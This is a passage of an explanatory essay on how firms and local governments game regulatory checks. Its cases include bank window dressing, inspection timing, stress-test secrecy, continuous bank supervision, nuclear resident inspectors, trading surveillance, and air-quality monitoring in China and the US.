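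Benjamin Munyan used confidential daily data to measure how banks' borrowing changed around reporting dates in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (2015), a working paper for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research. American banks had to report their leverage as an average over the quarter, while many foreign banks reported it only for the last day. At the end of each quarter, non-US banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from the main American repo market, about a tenth of the market and more than twice the fall during the turmoil of 2008. The borrowing came back within days. The difference in reporting rules is the most natural explanation, since foreign and American banks were trading in the same market on the same days.

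Window dressing of this kind is generally lawful, and the reported figures are true for the reporting date. Lehman Brothers went further before its collapse in September 2008. It gave lenders at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash and, because of that extra margin, recorded the loans as sales. The court-appointed examiner, Anton Valukas, found in 2010 that Lehman had removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet this way at the end of the second quarter of 2008. That lowered its reported net leverage from 13.9 to 12.1 times its capital. Lehman did not disclose this to investors.

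When these banks withdraw $170 billion for a night, the money-market funds that usually lend to them have to put their cash elsewhere, and borrowers that depend on the banks may pay much more for a few days. A regulator that looks only at quarter-ends also sees the banks at their safest.

The usual remedy is to use averages. If a bank cuts its assets by $170 billion for one day in a 90-day quarter, its daily average falls by only about $1.9 billion, so it has to stay smaller for most of the quarter to get the same benefit. Averaging three month-end figures would work much less well, because the bank could prepare for those three dates. Since 2023, the Basel Committee's standards have required large banks to disclose their leverage calculated using daily averages of repo and similar transactions, alongside the quarter-end figure.

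In March 2024 the Committee proposed a similar change to the extra capital that the world's most important banks must hold. Each bank's surcharge depends on a score for its size, complexity and links to other banks, which it calculates from year-end data. The surcharge rises in steps, so a bank slightly above a threshold can save a lot of capital by shrinking in December. Under the proposal, banks would report averages over the year for most of the score. The Committee took comments until June 2024. Banks object that some of the data are expensive to produce every day. That objection is fair for complex derivatives but weaker for repo, because a bank has to know each day what it has borrowed.

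### Announced checks and random ones

An obvious response to all this is to make the checks unpredictable. Whether that works depends on the penalty.

Suppose a firm gains 10 a day by cheating, and an inspector checks one day in six. If the firm knows which day, it behaves on that day and cheats on the other five, gaining 50. If the check is equally likely on any day, each day of cheating costs the firm a sixth of the fine on average, so the firm breaks even at a fine of 60. With a fine of 90, the expected cost is 15 a day, so the firm never cheats. With a fine of 30, the expected cost is only 5, so the firm cheats every day and pays the fine when caught.

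| Fine | Honest days in six if the firm knows the day | Honest days in six if the day is random |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 6 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 |

The announced check works better with the small fine because it concentrates the whole threat on one day. Cheating that day would cost the firm 30 and gain it 10, so the firm complies at least then. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, makes this argument about drivers and police. If there are too few patrols to deter speeding everywhere, the police do better to announce which stretch of road they will watch. The paper applies the same reasoning to schools. When pupils find learning hard, it is better to announce exactly what a test will cover, because they will at least learn that.

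Random inspections deter the firm throughout only if the inspector is as likely to come the day after a visit as on any other day. If the inspector instead picks one random day in each block of six, with the fine still at 90, the firm knows after the check that it is safe until the next block. It then cheats on every remaining day, an average of two and a half days in six.

A larger fine can also make up for rarer checks. With one check in sixty days, a fine above 600 would still deter the firm. But a firm can't pay more than it owns, and courts may not impose a penalty sixty times the gain from a day's offence. The inspector must also be able to keep the date secret. Zou considers random dates for the air monitors but sees a practical problem, since filter sampling takes a lot of fieldwork and the same local governments that have a reason to game the schedule would need notice.

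Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, work out when a regulator should inspect a firm that cares about its reputation but faces no fines. In their model, the quality of the firm's product is either high or low and changes at random, but effort makes high quality more likely. Each inspection costs the regulator money and reveals the current quality to the public. The regulator wants the cheapest schedule under which the firm always makes full effort.

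They prove that a regulator concerned only with effort should inspect at random, with the same chance of a visit at every moment. When dates are fixed, the firm has little reason to work just after an inspection, because quality may well change again before the next one. Just before an inspection, it has more reason to work than it needs. The regulator therefore has to set the dates close together to cover the slack period. In one of their numerical examples, taking the unit of time as a year, fixed inspections would have to come every six and a half months, or 1.84 times a year. By their formula, random inspections could average 1.34 a year, or 27% fewer.

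Scheduled reviews are best, however, if the firm needs no encouragement and the regulator mainly wants information. An inspection would reveal nothing new the day after the last one, but more as time passes and quality drifts, so a random visit may come too early to be useful. Varas and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which must undergo one type of check every 400 to 600 flight hours under American rules. Airlines already have strong reasons to prevent crashes, and the inspector is looking for faults they may have missed.

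Where both concerns matter, the best policy is for the regulator to leave a firm alone for a set period after each inspection. When the period ends, the regulator inspects some of the firms and moves the rest into a pool for random inspection. In the same example, the period lasts about two months, and the regulator inspects slightly under a quarter of the firms when it ends.

They also prove that random inspection is best when quality changes very quickly. A restaurant can clean its kitchen the night before a visit, Volkswagen's software could switch modes during a drive, and a bank can shrink its repo book overnight. Fixed dates are less of a problem where cheating leaves a trace. In the six-day example, the inspector sees only what happens on the day of the visit. If the firm's accounts or a worn part also showed what it did on the other five days, it couldn't safely cheat even if it knew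 the date.

The model leaves out fines. Varas and colleagues expect that limited fines would shift the balance back towards scheduled reviews, because firms would then need less extra encouragement. In the six-day example, a higher fine makes random checks work, but the two results are compatible because the problems differ. The inspector in the example can make only one check in the six days and wants the firm to be honest on as many of them as possible. The regulator in Varas and colleagues' model pays for as many inspections as full effort requires and chooses when to carry them out.

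The timing of inspections matters more when a fault does more harm each day it goes unnoticed. Suppose a fault appears just after an inspection. If it does 1 unit of harm every day, a check six days later finds it after 6 units and a daily check finds it after 1, so daily checks prevent 5 units of harm. If it does 1 unit on the first day, 2 on the second and so on, the six-day check finds it after 21 units and the daily check still finds it after 1, so daily checks prevent 20. A leaking pipe may be like the first case, and a bank that doubles its risky lending every few months is more like the second.

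If a new fault of the growing kind appears after every check, and each check costs c, the average daily cost of checking every n days is

(n + 1)/2 + c/n

which is lowest when n is about the square root of 2c. With a cost of 18 per check, the regulator should check every six days. If better instruments cut the cost to 0.5, it should check every day. If the harm grows four times as fast, the best interval halves. Varas and colleagues reach a similar result in a version of their model where quality drifts continuously: only the cost of an inspection relative to the cost of uncertainty matters, and when inspections are cheap by that standard, the regulator should schedule them and bring them closer together as the ratio falls. Constant monitoring is the limit of that process. It makes sense where looking is cheap and delay is expensive.

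### Should banks see the stress test in advance?

Regulators may also have to decide how much of a test's content to reveal. Each year the Federal Reserve devises a hypothetical severe recession and uses its own models to estimate how much each large bank would lose. Since 2020 the result has set part of each bank's capital requirement. For instance, if a bank's capital would fall from 12% of its risk-weighted assets to 8%, the bank must hold a buffer of at least four percentage points on top of the minimum. The Federal Reserve traditionally announced the scenario only after the date of the balance sheets being tested, and described its models without publishing them in full.

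Banks argued that this was unfair because a requirement worth billions of dollars depended on calculations they could not see, check or challenge. The requirement could also jump from one year to the next without much change in a bank's business, which made planning difficult. In December 2024 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, and four other business groups sued the Federal Reserve. They argued that the models and scenarios were in effect rules, so the law required the agency to put them out for public comment. A practical argument for disclosure is that outsiders can find mistakes in a model only if they can see it.

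The argument for keeping the models secret is that a bank that had them could look for assets whose losses the models underestimate and buy more of those, which would improve its result without reducing its real risk. The Federal Reserve gave roughly this reason in 2019, when it released more detail about its models but declined to publish everything. It also worried that banks would copy its models instead of building their own, and would then tend to hold similar assets and miss the same dangers.

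Keeping the stress test secret can make sense even though the capital rules are public, because the test is useful partly as a second check. A bank that has gamed the capital rules by arranging its business around the published risk weights can still do badly in a test that it couldn't prepare for in the same way. If it can optimise against both, the second check adds less. Lazear's argument for announcing a test doesn't transfer well to large banks, because it applies where the threat is too weak to produce effort on everything the test might cover, and a large bank already has a great deal at stake in the result.

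The United States has once published the full details of a regulatory stress test, the one that set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These two companies owned or guaranteed much of the country's mortgage debt. Frame, Gerardi and Willen found in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) that the regulator never updated the model's equations or estimates while the rule was in force, and that its scenario for house prices was too mild. The government had to take over both companies in September 2008. The case supports the worry that a model that has to go through public consultation will change more slowly than the market it describes. It doesn't prove that the companies gamed the test, since a secret model that nobody updated would have failed as well.

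In October 2025 the Federal Reserve's board voted to propose publishing the models and seeking comment on them and on each year's scenarios. Michael Barr, formerly its vice chair for supervision, voted against. In February 2026 the board kept banks' existing buffers in place until 2027 to give itself time to consider the comments. The proposal would also move the date of the tested balance sheet from the end of December to the end of September, before the draft scenarios come out, so that a bank couldn't rearrange its assets to suit a particular recession. The earlier date would do less to stop banks from exploiting the models. These change little from year to year, so a bank that knew which assets' losses they underestimated could buy those assets in August.

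## What does a continuous supervisor do that an inspector does not?

Supervisors of the largest American banks spend most of their time reading a bank's internal reports and questioning its managers, and they follow an annual plan that the bank never sees. In *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017) described this method at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where they worked. They used internal records up to 2014 and discussions with supervisors, and did not assess whether the method was efficient.

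### A year at one bank

The New York Fed had a dedicated team for each of the largest firms it supervised. Teams ranged from 8 to 21 people and averaged 12. Each team also worked with an average of nine specialists, who each covered a particular risk, such as loan losses or running short of cash.

Most team members have a counterpart at the bank. The head of the team deals with the chief executive and the board, the financial analysts with the chief financial officer, and other staff with the people who run each line of business. Risk specialists meet the internal auditors and the chief risk officer's staff. Team members have to move on after about five years, partly so that they don't adopt the bank's point of view. In practice, heads of teams at the largest firms had stayed an average of only 2.3 years.

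These teams long worked from offices inside the banks, where they spent about 90% of their hours in the decade before 2014. In 2014 the share was only 55%, because by then they could read the banks' systems remotely. The New York Fed was moving them back to its own building, where they could talk to each other more easily and stay more independent. Continuous supervisors therefore need access to a bank's information more than they need an office there.

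At the start of each year, the head of the supervisory team drafts a plan based on the team's view of the bank's main risks. There is always more work than staff, so a committee of senior officials from across the Federal Reserve sets priorities for all the largest firms together. Some examinations are compulsory. According to the Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025), the staff manual for supervising these firms, the rest cover topics that already worry supervisors, have caused trouble at a similar bank, or haven't been examined recently. Officials can change the plan during the year.

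The team then receives daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on the bank's business and risks. It can demand any report the bank produces, and is especially interested in those written for senior managers and the board, because they show what the decision-makers knew. No team could study all these reports closely, so its members mostly look for changes and ask about them.

Some meetings have an agenda, while in others managers talk about whatever they think is important. Supervisors might ask, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often put the same question to several people, since conflicting answers may mean something is wrong. An inspector with a checklist could ask the same questions but would have no use for the answers.

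In 2014, this routine monitoring and miscellaneous tasks took the equivalent of 113 of the 189 staff working on the largest firms. Another 21 worked on less formal inquiries into particular concerns, 25 on examinations of single firms, and 30 on work covering several firms. Examinations therefore took less than a third of the staff's time.

Examiners start a formal examination by sending the bank a letter that lists what they will examine and which documents they want. They then interview staff, test a selection of transactions, present their conclusions at a closing meeting and send a written report. For an urgent concern, the 2025 manual allows a team of three to five examiners to announce a narrower examination by email. The bank always has some warning, so it could clean up just for the examination, as local governments did for the air monitors. But the same examiners read the bank's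 reports in the months before and after, and a sudden improvement would give them a reason to ask questions.

In a horizontal review, supervisors examine the same question at several banks. They can send one group of examiners to all the banks or give the same instructions to the supervisory team assigned to each bank. A single group suits a new activity, for which normal practice is not yet known, while using the assigned teams makes better use of what they know about their banks. Either way, supervisors can spot a bank whose estimates or methods differ from those of the others, which is very hard to do when looking at only one bank.

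Since the start of 2026, the Federal Reserve has included fewer banks in each of these reviews for large banks below the top tier. It used to review nearly all of those banks together with a uniform scope, and now chooses groups of banks with similar size and risks (*Supervision and Regulation Report*, 2026). This should save time and make comparisons fairer, but the smaller groups will make it harder to tell an unusual bank from a normal one.

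When supervisors find a weakness, they usually issue a "matter requiring attention", a confidential written finding that the bank must address within a reasonable time. More serious problems become "matters requiring immediate attention". From January 2011 to November 2014, the New York Fed issued the largest firms about 1,340 matters requiring attention and 160 requiring immediate attention. Over the same period it took part in only about 20 formal enforcement actions, such as written agreements and orders to stop a practice. These have legal force, and a bank that breaks one can face fines or limits on its growth. Supervisors can start with a formal action if the problem is bad enough, but Eisenbach and colleagues' figures show that they rarely do.

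Findings take a long time to close, partly because supervisors want evidence that a repair will last. Ordinary findings that the New York Fed had closed by November 2014 had been open for an average of 1.4 years. Supervisors also cause some of the delay. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026) reviewed findings from horizontal reviews at large banks outside the top tier and found that, in most cases, staff took several months to confirm a repair after the bank had submitted its evidence.

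Supervisors rate the bank at the end of the year. For the largest banks, the rating now covers capital, access to cash, and governance and controls. The 2025 manual bases ratings only on examinations, so a concern that arises in routine monitoring can't affect the rating until it has been through an examination. That makes ratings easier to defend but slower to change. A poor rating can restrict a bank's mergers and expansion and, according to Tarullo, raise its deposit insurance premiums. He also notes that banks address supervisors' concerns considerably more diligently when they want approval for a merger, which is usually time-sensitive.

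The eight largest American banks had 121 open findings at the end of 2025, about 15 each. In November 2014 the New York Fed alone had about 710 open at the largest firms it supervised, a group of about a dozen that included insurers and foreign banks. The groups are too different for an exact comparison. Banks have repaired many weaknesses since then, but the Federal Reserve has also raised the threshold for a finding. In October 2025 it told examiners to concentrate on deficiencies that significantly threaten a bank's safety and to give less priority to faults in procedure and paperwork. In February 2026 it began reviewing existing findings, and it closes those that don't meet the new standard or downgrades them to "observations". When the Federal Reserve (2025) published the manual in December 2025, it warned that it had not yet updated the text to reflect the new standard.

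### Why supervisors begin with the bank's own controls

The eight largest banks held $16.7 trillion of assets at the end of 2025, an average of about $2.1 trillion each. About twenty supervisors can't check every loan and trade at a bank that size, so they first judge whether the bank can find, measure and control its own risks, and leave the daily work of doing so to the bank.

Assessing a bank's processes is efficient because a bad process produces the same mistake repeatedly. A lending department that never verifies borrowers' income may make thousands of bad loans, not just the one that results from a loan officer misjudging a single borrower. The assessment also helps supervisors decide how far to trust the bank's reports, which are the source of almost everything else they know about it.

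They then test selected data to see whether the process works as the bank describes it. Suppose a bank has a million loans and has misjudged the risk of 1% of them. If examiners check 300 loans at random, the chance that they find at least one of the misjudged loans is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A fairly small sample is therefore enough to expose a common fault. But if the bank has hidden problems in only a hundred of the million loans, the same sample has about a 3% chance of including one. To find those loans, supervisors need a reason to look in a particular place, such as a department whose profits have grown much faster than its reported risks.

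Supervisors can also come to treat a bank's controls as a proxy for how safely it lends. If they reward thick policy manuals and committees that keep good minutes, a bank can supply both without lending any more carefully. The New York Fed had partly recognised this by 2011, when it reorganised its teams to spend less effort on risk management for its own sake and more on how each bank made its money. The 2025 instruction to put financial risk ahead of paperwork addresses the same problem, but supervisors who follow it may miss early warnings, because poor procedures are often visible before the losses they cause.

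### The "uncommitted" credit line under each system

Tarullo has heard about "uncommitted" credit lines, on which a bank may refuse any request to borrow. A bank might, for example, replace a two-year, $100 million line that required $4 million of capital with an uncommitted line that requires none. The company's contact at the bank then assures its finance director that the money will always be available.

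In a crisis, many customers may ask for their money in the same week, and the bank will have to either break its promises or make loans for which it has set aside no capital or cash.

A standard report misses the promise because the form has no place for it. Under the FDIC (2009) instructions for one of the main regulatory returns, a bank had to report an unused credit line only if it had charged a fee for the line or was legally bound to lend, so it did not have to report an uncommitted line without a fee. As with the 364-day lines, an inspector would find every entry correct, even if the bank filed the forms more often.

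A dedicated team would have several chances to notice. Supervisors' findings are confidential, so there is no public case to follow, but the methods Eisenbach and colleagues describe suggest how an inquiry might go. The team's corporate lending specialist sees that committed lines have fallen by a third in a year, while the bank has kept the same customers and earns as much from them as before. The customers may simply need less standby credit, but an internal report still shows a limit of $100 million for each one, which suggests that the bank's own risk managers expect to lend it.

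The supervisors then ask several people what would happen if a customer asked for the full amount during a crisis. The sales manager says the bank would never let a good client down. The treasurer, who has to find the cash, has made no provision because the lines are uncommitted. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but the bank can't rely on both.

Next, the team asks for every request to borrow on these lines over the past two years and the bank's decision on each. If the bank never refused, that would not prove much, because the customers might all have been creditworthy. It would be stronger evidence if the bank had kept lending to companies whose finances were deteriorating, especially if its credit officers had objected and the sales staff had cited an assurance. A horizontal review could show whether other banks' lines work the same way.

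The team could require the bank to keep a record of the lines, include them in its plans for a cash shortage and stop its staff from giving assurances it doesn't intend to count as commitments. If an assurance proved legally binding, the bank would have to report the line as a commitment and hold capital against it. These steps would protect the existing capital rule without tightening it, as Tarullo recommends. Under the Federal Reserve's new standard, though, a small volume of such lines might merit only an observation.

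The supervisor's method can fail at any of these points. A team with other priorities may not follow up the fall in commitments, and an assurance given over lunch may leave no record. But the inspector's method fails even when the inspector carries it out correctly.

In March 2026, the US banking agencies proposed to change the rule as well, according to *A Closer Look at the Expanded Definition of "Commitment"* (2026) by the law firm Duane Morris. Banks had asked the agencies about uncommitted lines and were treating these lines inconsistently. The new definition would cover any contract in which a bank and a customer agree terms for future lending, even if the bank can refuse each request. Lines that the bank can cancel unconditionally would count at 10%, as in the final Basel 3 standards. The agencies reason that a bank may be reluctant to cancel on a customer it wants to keep.

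For a $100 million line to an ordinary company, the requirement at the 8% minimum would be:

$100 million × 10% × 100% × 8% = $0.8 million

That is still only a fifth of the $4 million in the original example, so a bank would still save money by replacing a promise with a private assurance, though less than before. The rule would also charge banks that do intend to refuse risky requests. Central Banking's *US regulators throw banks a curveball on committed credit lines* quotes a capital expert who was surprised by the charge because the lines are essentially not binding. Retail Banker International reports that five business groups also objected, warning that the new definitions could set requirements too high for the actual risk and that regulators had not properly measured the effect.

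A formula has to treat all such lines alike, whereas a supervisor can distinguish a bank that refuses requests from one that never would. But a formula doesn't depend on a busy team asking the right question. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported that the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise its new capital rules on 1 December 2026. A supervisor who found the practice at one bank could have raised it the same week.

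### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at a typical operating power plant. It began the programme in the late 1970s and expanded it after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The inspectors live nearby, work at the plant full-time and normally stay no more than seven years.

On an ordinary day they might visit the control room, attend the managers' morning meeting and watch a test of an emergency pump. They also read the plant's log of faults, in which workers record everything from a leaking valve to a missed procedure. Like bank supervisors, they want to know whether the company finds and fixes its own problems. Specialists from regional offices visit to cover subjects such as radiation protection and security.

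Physical presence is more useful at a plant than in a bank because an inspector can see a corroded pipe or hear a pump running badly. Federal rules also make it hard for a plant to prepare for a visit. The owner must give inspectors the same immediate access that regular employees have, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. A resident inspector can therefore make an unannounced check on any day, at almost no extra cost.

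Much of the work follows written procedures, and a standard process assigns each finding one of four colours according to its importance for safety. A plant with worse results gets more inspections. The inspectors therefore have less room for personal judgement than bank supervisors do, but they still choose which equipment to look at and which log entries to pursue.

The programme was still part of American nuclear oversight in 2026, but the rules around it were under review. An executive order of May 2025 had told the Commission to revise its reactor oversight process to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks, as part of a wider overhaul with a target of November 2026 for final rules. Reducing scheduled inspections might give resident inspectors more time to follow up what they notice, but it would weaken them if the Commission also cut their numbers or the specialists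 they call on.

### Automated surveillance of securities trading

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees American securities brokers and is supervised by the government's Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers and exchanges report each order a customer places for shares or options, any changes to it, and its execution or cancellation. On a busy day this produces hundreds of billions of records, which FINRA's computers search for signs of manipulation.

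FINRA's systems look for patterns such as spoofing. A trader who wants to sell shares places large orders to buy them, which makes demand look strong and pushes up the price. The trader then sells at the higher price and cancels the buy orders before anyone can fill them. A person watching one broker might miss this if the trader placed the buy orders there and sold through another, but FINRA's systems can combine the records from both.

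No dedicated team could watch trading so completely. But the computers receive only the data in the standard format, which includes an order's time, price and size but not the reason for it. If an executive tells a friend about a takeover at dinner, the system may flag the friend's well-timed purchase, but it has no record of the conversation. To establish what happened, FINRA's staff then have to demand messages and question the people involved, which they have the power to do at the firms they regulate.

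### English water companies

England is introducing company-specific supervision of its water industry, which was long regulated through reports and comparisons. Ofwat, the economic regulator for water in England and Wales, sets price limits every five years, largely by comparing companies' costs and performance. The companies themselves have taken many of the samples that show whether their treated sewage is clean enough to release.

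Ofwat reported in 2019 that Southern Water had manipulated sampling at some of its treatment works between 2010 and 2017. Staff knew when samples were due, and at some sites they made sure there was no treated water to sample, in some cases by taking sewage away in tankers. This made the works appear to perform better than they did, and the company avoided penalties under Ofwat's price controls. It agreed to pay £126 million, almost all of it as rebates to customers. The method resembles the behaviour around American air monitors, except that Southern Water also collected the evidence itself.

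In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, led by the former Bank of England deputy governor Jon Cunliffe, recommended replacing Ofwat with a single regulator that would also take over environmental and drinking-water oversight of water companies. It wanted the new body to rely less on statistical comparisons and more on supervisors who understood each company's finances, management and equipment. The government accepted the main idea and, in a January 2026 white paper, promised a dedicated team for each company. It also planned unannounced inspections and regular checks on the condition of pipes and treatment works.

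Water companies change slowly, so speed is a weaker reason for continuous supervision here than in banking. The stronger reason is that much of their equipment is underground and they know far more about it than any regulator. A company can report good results for years while it postpones repairs, and two companies with the same costs may have pipes in very different condition. A team that knows the company could ask which repairs its engineers requested and its managers refused. The plan is too new to show whether such teams will do better than Ofwat did.

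### What it costs and who pays

Close supervision requires many people for each firm. The New York Fed had about 675 supervisory staff at the end of 2014, with the equivalent of about 240 working on the largest firms. Other agencies also send examiners to many of the same banks, and the banks employ people to respond to all of these examiners and supervisors.

The supervised firms usually pay for their supervision. Since 2012 the Federal Reserve has charged large banking companies for it, and it expected to collect about $440 million for the first year. Most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget comes from the companies it regulates. A power reactor's owner has recently paid a little over $5 million a year, plus an hourly rate for inspections and other work on that plant. FINRA depends mainly on fees from brokers, and Ofwat on fees from water companies. Charging the firms protects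 taxpayers, although customers probably bear some of the cost through higher prices.

A dedicated team makes sense only if the firm is large enough, or dangerous enough, to justify the expense. The Federal Reserve supervised 3,316 community banking organisations at the end of 2025, with $3.1 trillion of assets between them, or about $935 million each. Suppose a team of 21 costs $300,000 per person, or $6.3 million a year, and a bank earns 1.1% of its assets, the recent American average:

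| | Average community bank | Average of the eight largest |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $935 million | $2.1 trillion |
| Annual profit | $10 million | $23 billion |
| Cost of the team as a share of profit | about 60% | about 0.03% |

Giving every community bank a team of that size would take nearly 70,000 people, compared with 168 for the eight largest banks. A community bank's failure would also do far less damage, because deposit insurance would protect most customers and other banks could take over its business. Examiners therefore visit small banks periodically and judge their condition as of a particular date.

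The same trade-off helps explain the other arrangements. The United States has nuclear plants at only about 54 sites, so it can afford resident inspectors, and a serious accident at one site could make a large area uninhabitable. England has fewer than twenty large water companies, and their customers can't switch to another supplier. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms, too many for a team at each, but their trades fit a standard format that computers can check. Where there are thousands of firms and no such format, as with restaurants or building sites, regulators can do little more than inspect occasionally.

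## Does closer and more constant monitoring reduce gaming?

Closer monitoring seems to reduce gaming, but the evidence is piecemeal. Continuous supervision combines constant measurement, freedom for officials to choose what they examine, and long familiarity with one firm. Researchers have studied each in a different setting, but no study isolates their combined effect. Most of the studies also measure pollution, bank risk or losses rather than gaming itself. A factory that pollutes less after an inspection may have stopped either gaming a rule or openly breaking one.

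### China's automatic air monitors

The best direct evidence of gaming comes from China, where city officials once reported their own cities' air quality. The central government made cleaner air one of the targets that affected their promotion, but local environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central government, which did not validate them. An official could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number.

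In 2012 the government began connecting monitoring stations to a network that sends readings to the centre in real time, publishes them every hour, and raises an alert if a station's readings differ from those of others nearby. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compares readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city switched to the new system. Air quality should not change overnight, so a sudden jump in the readings would show how much officials had been under-reporting.

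Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to ten micrometres across) rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre immediately after the switch, or 35% of the average level afterwards. Neither satellite readings nor readings from American consulates in five cities jumped on those dates. The jump in reported levels was larger, at 57 micrograms, among the 84 cities that switched on their deadline. Cities that switched earlier might have hidden some of the jump by choosing a season when the air was getting cleaner.

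Seven to twelve months later, reported levels were still roughly a quarter to a third higher than they would have been without the switch, judging by nearby stations that had not yet made it. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the main results and found that they held up under different ways of accounting for the weather.

Officials had under-reported mainly PM10, the pollutant that determined a city's official pollution score more than 90% of the time. Readings of nitrogen dioxide, which rarely affected the score, rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. Among the 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 showed a statistically clear jump, and these tended to be poorer and more polluted. Greenstone and colleagues found no reliable link between the size of a city's jump and the share of its officials convicted of corruption, which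 suggests that the target mattered more than officials' general honesty.

The cities used the same PM10 instruments before and after the switch, so better equipment can't explain the result. The main change was that local officials no longer handled the numbers the government used to judge them. The study can't separate the effects of real-time transmission, automatic cross-checks and publication, because they were introduced together. It also measures only the honesty of reporting, so it doesn't show whether monitoring made the air cleaner. China's air did improve in those years, but better data were only one part of a much larger campaign against pollution.

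Residents also responded to the new information. Online searches for face masks roughly tripled after the switch, and searches for air filters rose by 17% to 20%. News coverage of pollution increased at the same time, so some people may have been reacting to the news rather than the higher readings. Still, the false readings had probably led some people to take too few precautions.

Automation did not end the problem. Turiel and Kaufmann, in *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, compared government stations with American diplomatic ones in five cities between 2015 and 2017, after the switch. In four of the five, the government stations reported systematically lower levels when pollution was high. Stations in different parts of a city will naturally give different readings, but location alone would not explain why the government's were lower in this way on the dirtiest days.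 A secure data connection protects a reading only after the instrument has taken it, and Chinese media have reported people spraying water in front of monitors, which cleans the air around the instrument.

### American monitors that go offline

In the United States, state and local governments run the air monitors that show whether they meet federal standards. Daily monitoring removes the gaps Zou found around monitors that run once every six days, but only if the monitors stay on. The EPA typically lets each monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a quarter. It then ignores the missing days, in effect assuming they were like the others.

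In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge from Fort Lee, New Jersey, as political revenge, causing five days of traffic jams. A particle monitor in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA investigated and blamed an equipment malfunction.

Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, examined whether the same monitor also tended to stop when local officials expected bad air. They identified those times from the pollution alerts that officials send to the public, often a day ahead. The monitor normally delivered 88% of its scheduled readings. Across 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, that share fell by 10 percentage points over the week surrounding an alert and by nearly 29 points at its lowest.

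With only 21 alerts, the drop might have been due to chance. The researchers therefore reassigned the alerts to random dates 5,000 times and measured the change each time. Only 1.4% of the random versions produced a change as large as the real one.

They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors across the country and flagged 11.7% of them, or about 159. If nobody were gaming, the test would still flag 5% by chance, or about 68 monitors, so many of the flagged monitors may be false positives. But chance would produce as many monitors that ran more often around alerts as monitors that ran less often, and almost all of the excess was in monitors that ran less often. The flagged monitors were clustered, with 60% of them in 14 metropolitan areas. The test flagged 23 of 86 monitors in the Phoenix area but very few of the many in Chicago. Most monitors showed no change around alerts, so the problem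 seems to lie with particular local agencies.

Flags were also more common in counties that had broken the federal standards and therefore had more to gain from a lower average. EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that local agencies may instead be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. The researchers have no record of anybody switching off a monitor to hide pollution, so they can't rule this out. Even so, maintenance on high-pollution days would bias the data in the same way. Using readings from other monitors nearby, they estimated that fine particles exceeded the level of the annual standard on 23% of the flagged monitors' missing days. At monitors without flags, pollution on missing days was similar to pollution on other days.

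### What should a missing day cost?

A few missing days can change the result. Suppose a quarter has 70 clean days with 12 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter and 20 dirty days with 26. The true average is 15.1, just above the old annual standard of 15. If the monitor misses five of the dirty days, the average falls to 14.5, even though the monitor recorded 94% of days. If every quarter went the same way, a county that broke the standard would appear to meet it.

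Mu and colleagues set out the agency's choice in a simple model. Let c be the cost of taking a reading, v the extra penalty for reporting one more dirty day, and m the extra penalty for one more missing day. The agency gains by recording a clean day if m is at least c, but it gains by recording a dirty day only if

m ≥ c + v

Suppose a reading costs the agency 1 and reporting a dirty day costs it another 10. If the penalty for a missing day is 5, the agency records every clean day and skips every dirty one. The penalty has to reach 11 before the agency records every day. A moderate penalty may therefore produce a record that looks nearly complete but is badly biased. In the full model, the penalties for missing days and for reported dirty days both grow as those days add up, so an agency with many dirty days reports some of them and hides the rest.

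The EPA has dealt with this problem more firmly at power stations. Under its Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide through tradable permits, power stations must measure their emissions continuously. If a station captures less than 90% of its hourly readings, the EPA fills the gaps with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. A station that switches off its monitor then has to hold permits for emissions at that level, so it gains nothing unless its real emissions are even higher. Mu and colleagues report that people credit this rule for the programme's almost perfect compliance.

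Filling gaps with the worst value also punishes honest breakdowns. In the example above, the three ways of treating five missing days would give these averages:

| Treatment of missing days | Monitor misses five dirty days | Monitor misses five clean days |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 14.5 | 15.3 |
| Use the highest recent value | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Use an accurate estimate | 15.1 | 15.1 |

A power station can avoid most breakdowns by buying a spare instrument, so the strict rule is reasonable there. For outdoor air, Mu and colleagues suggest estimating the missing readings. An average of monitors within 20 miles, weighted toward the closest, explained 81% of the variation in actual readings but was available for only 39% of the missing ones. A model based partly on satellite data could fill every gap, but it is much harder for a county to check. The researchers propose using such estimates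 at least to trigger an investigation, which would remove much of the benefit of a convenient breakdown without treating every broken monitor as an offence.

China moved in a similar direction when it automated its network, raising the minimum number of days of readings a station needed to calculate an annual PM10 average from 60 to 324. That still allows about 41 missing days, but it leaves far less room to choose which days to report.

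### Letting inspectors choose their targets

Inspectors still have to check for many harms in person, and a regulator with too few inspectors has to choose where to send them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when officials lose some of that choice. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board can close a polluting plant, cut off its utilities or force it to install new equipment, but it had been inspecting many plants less often than the rules required.

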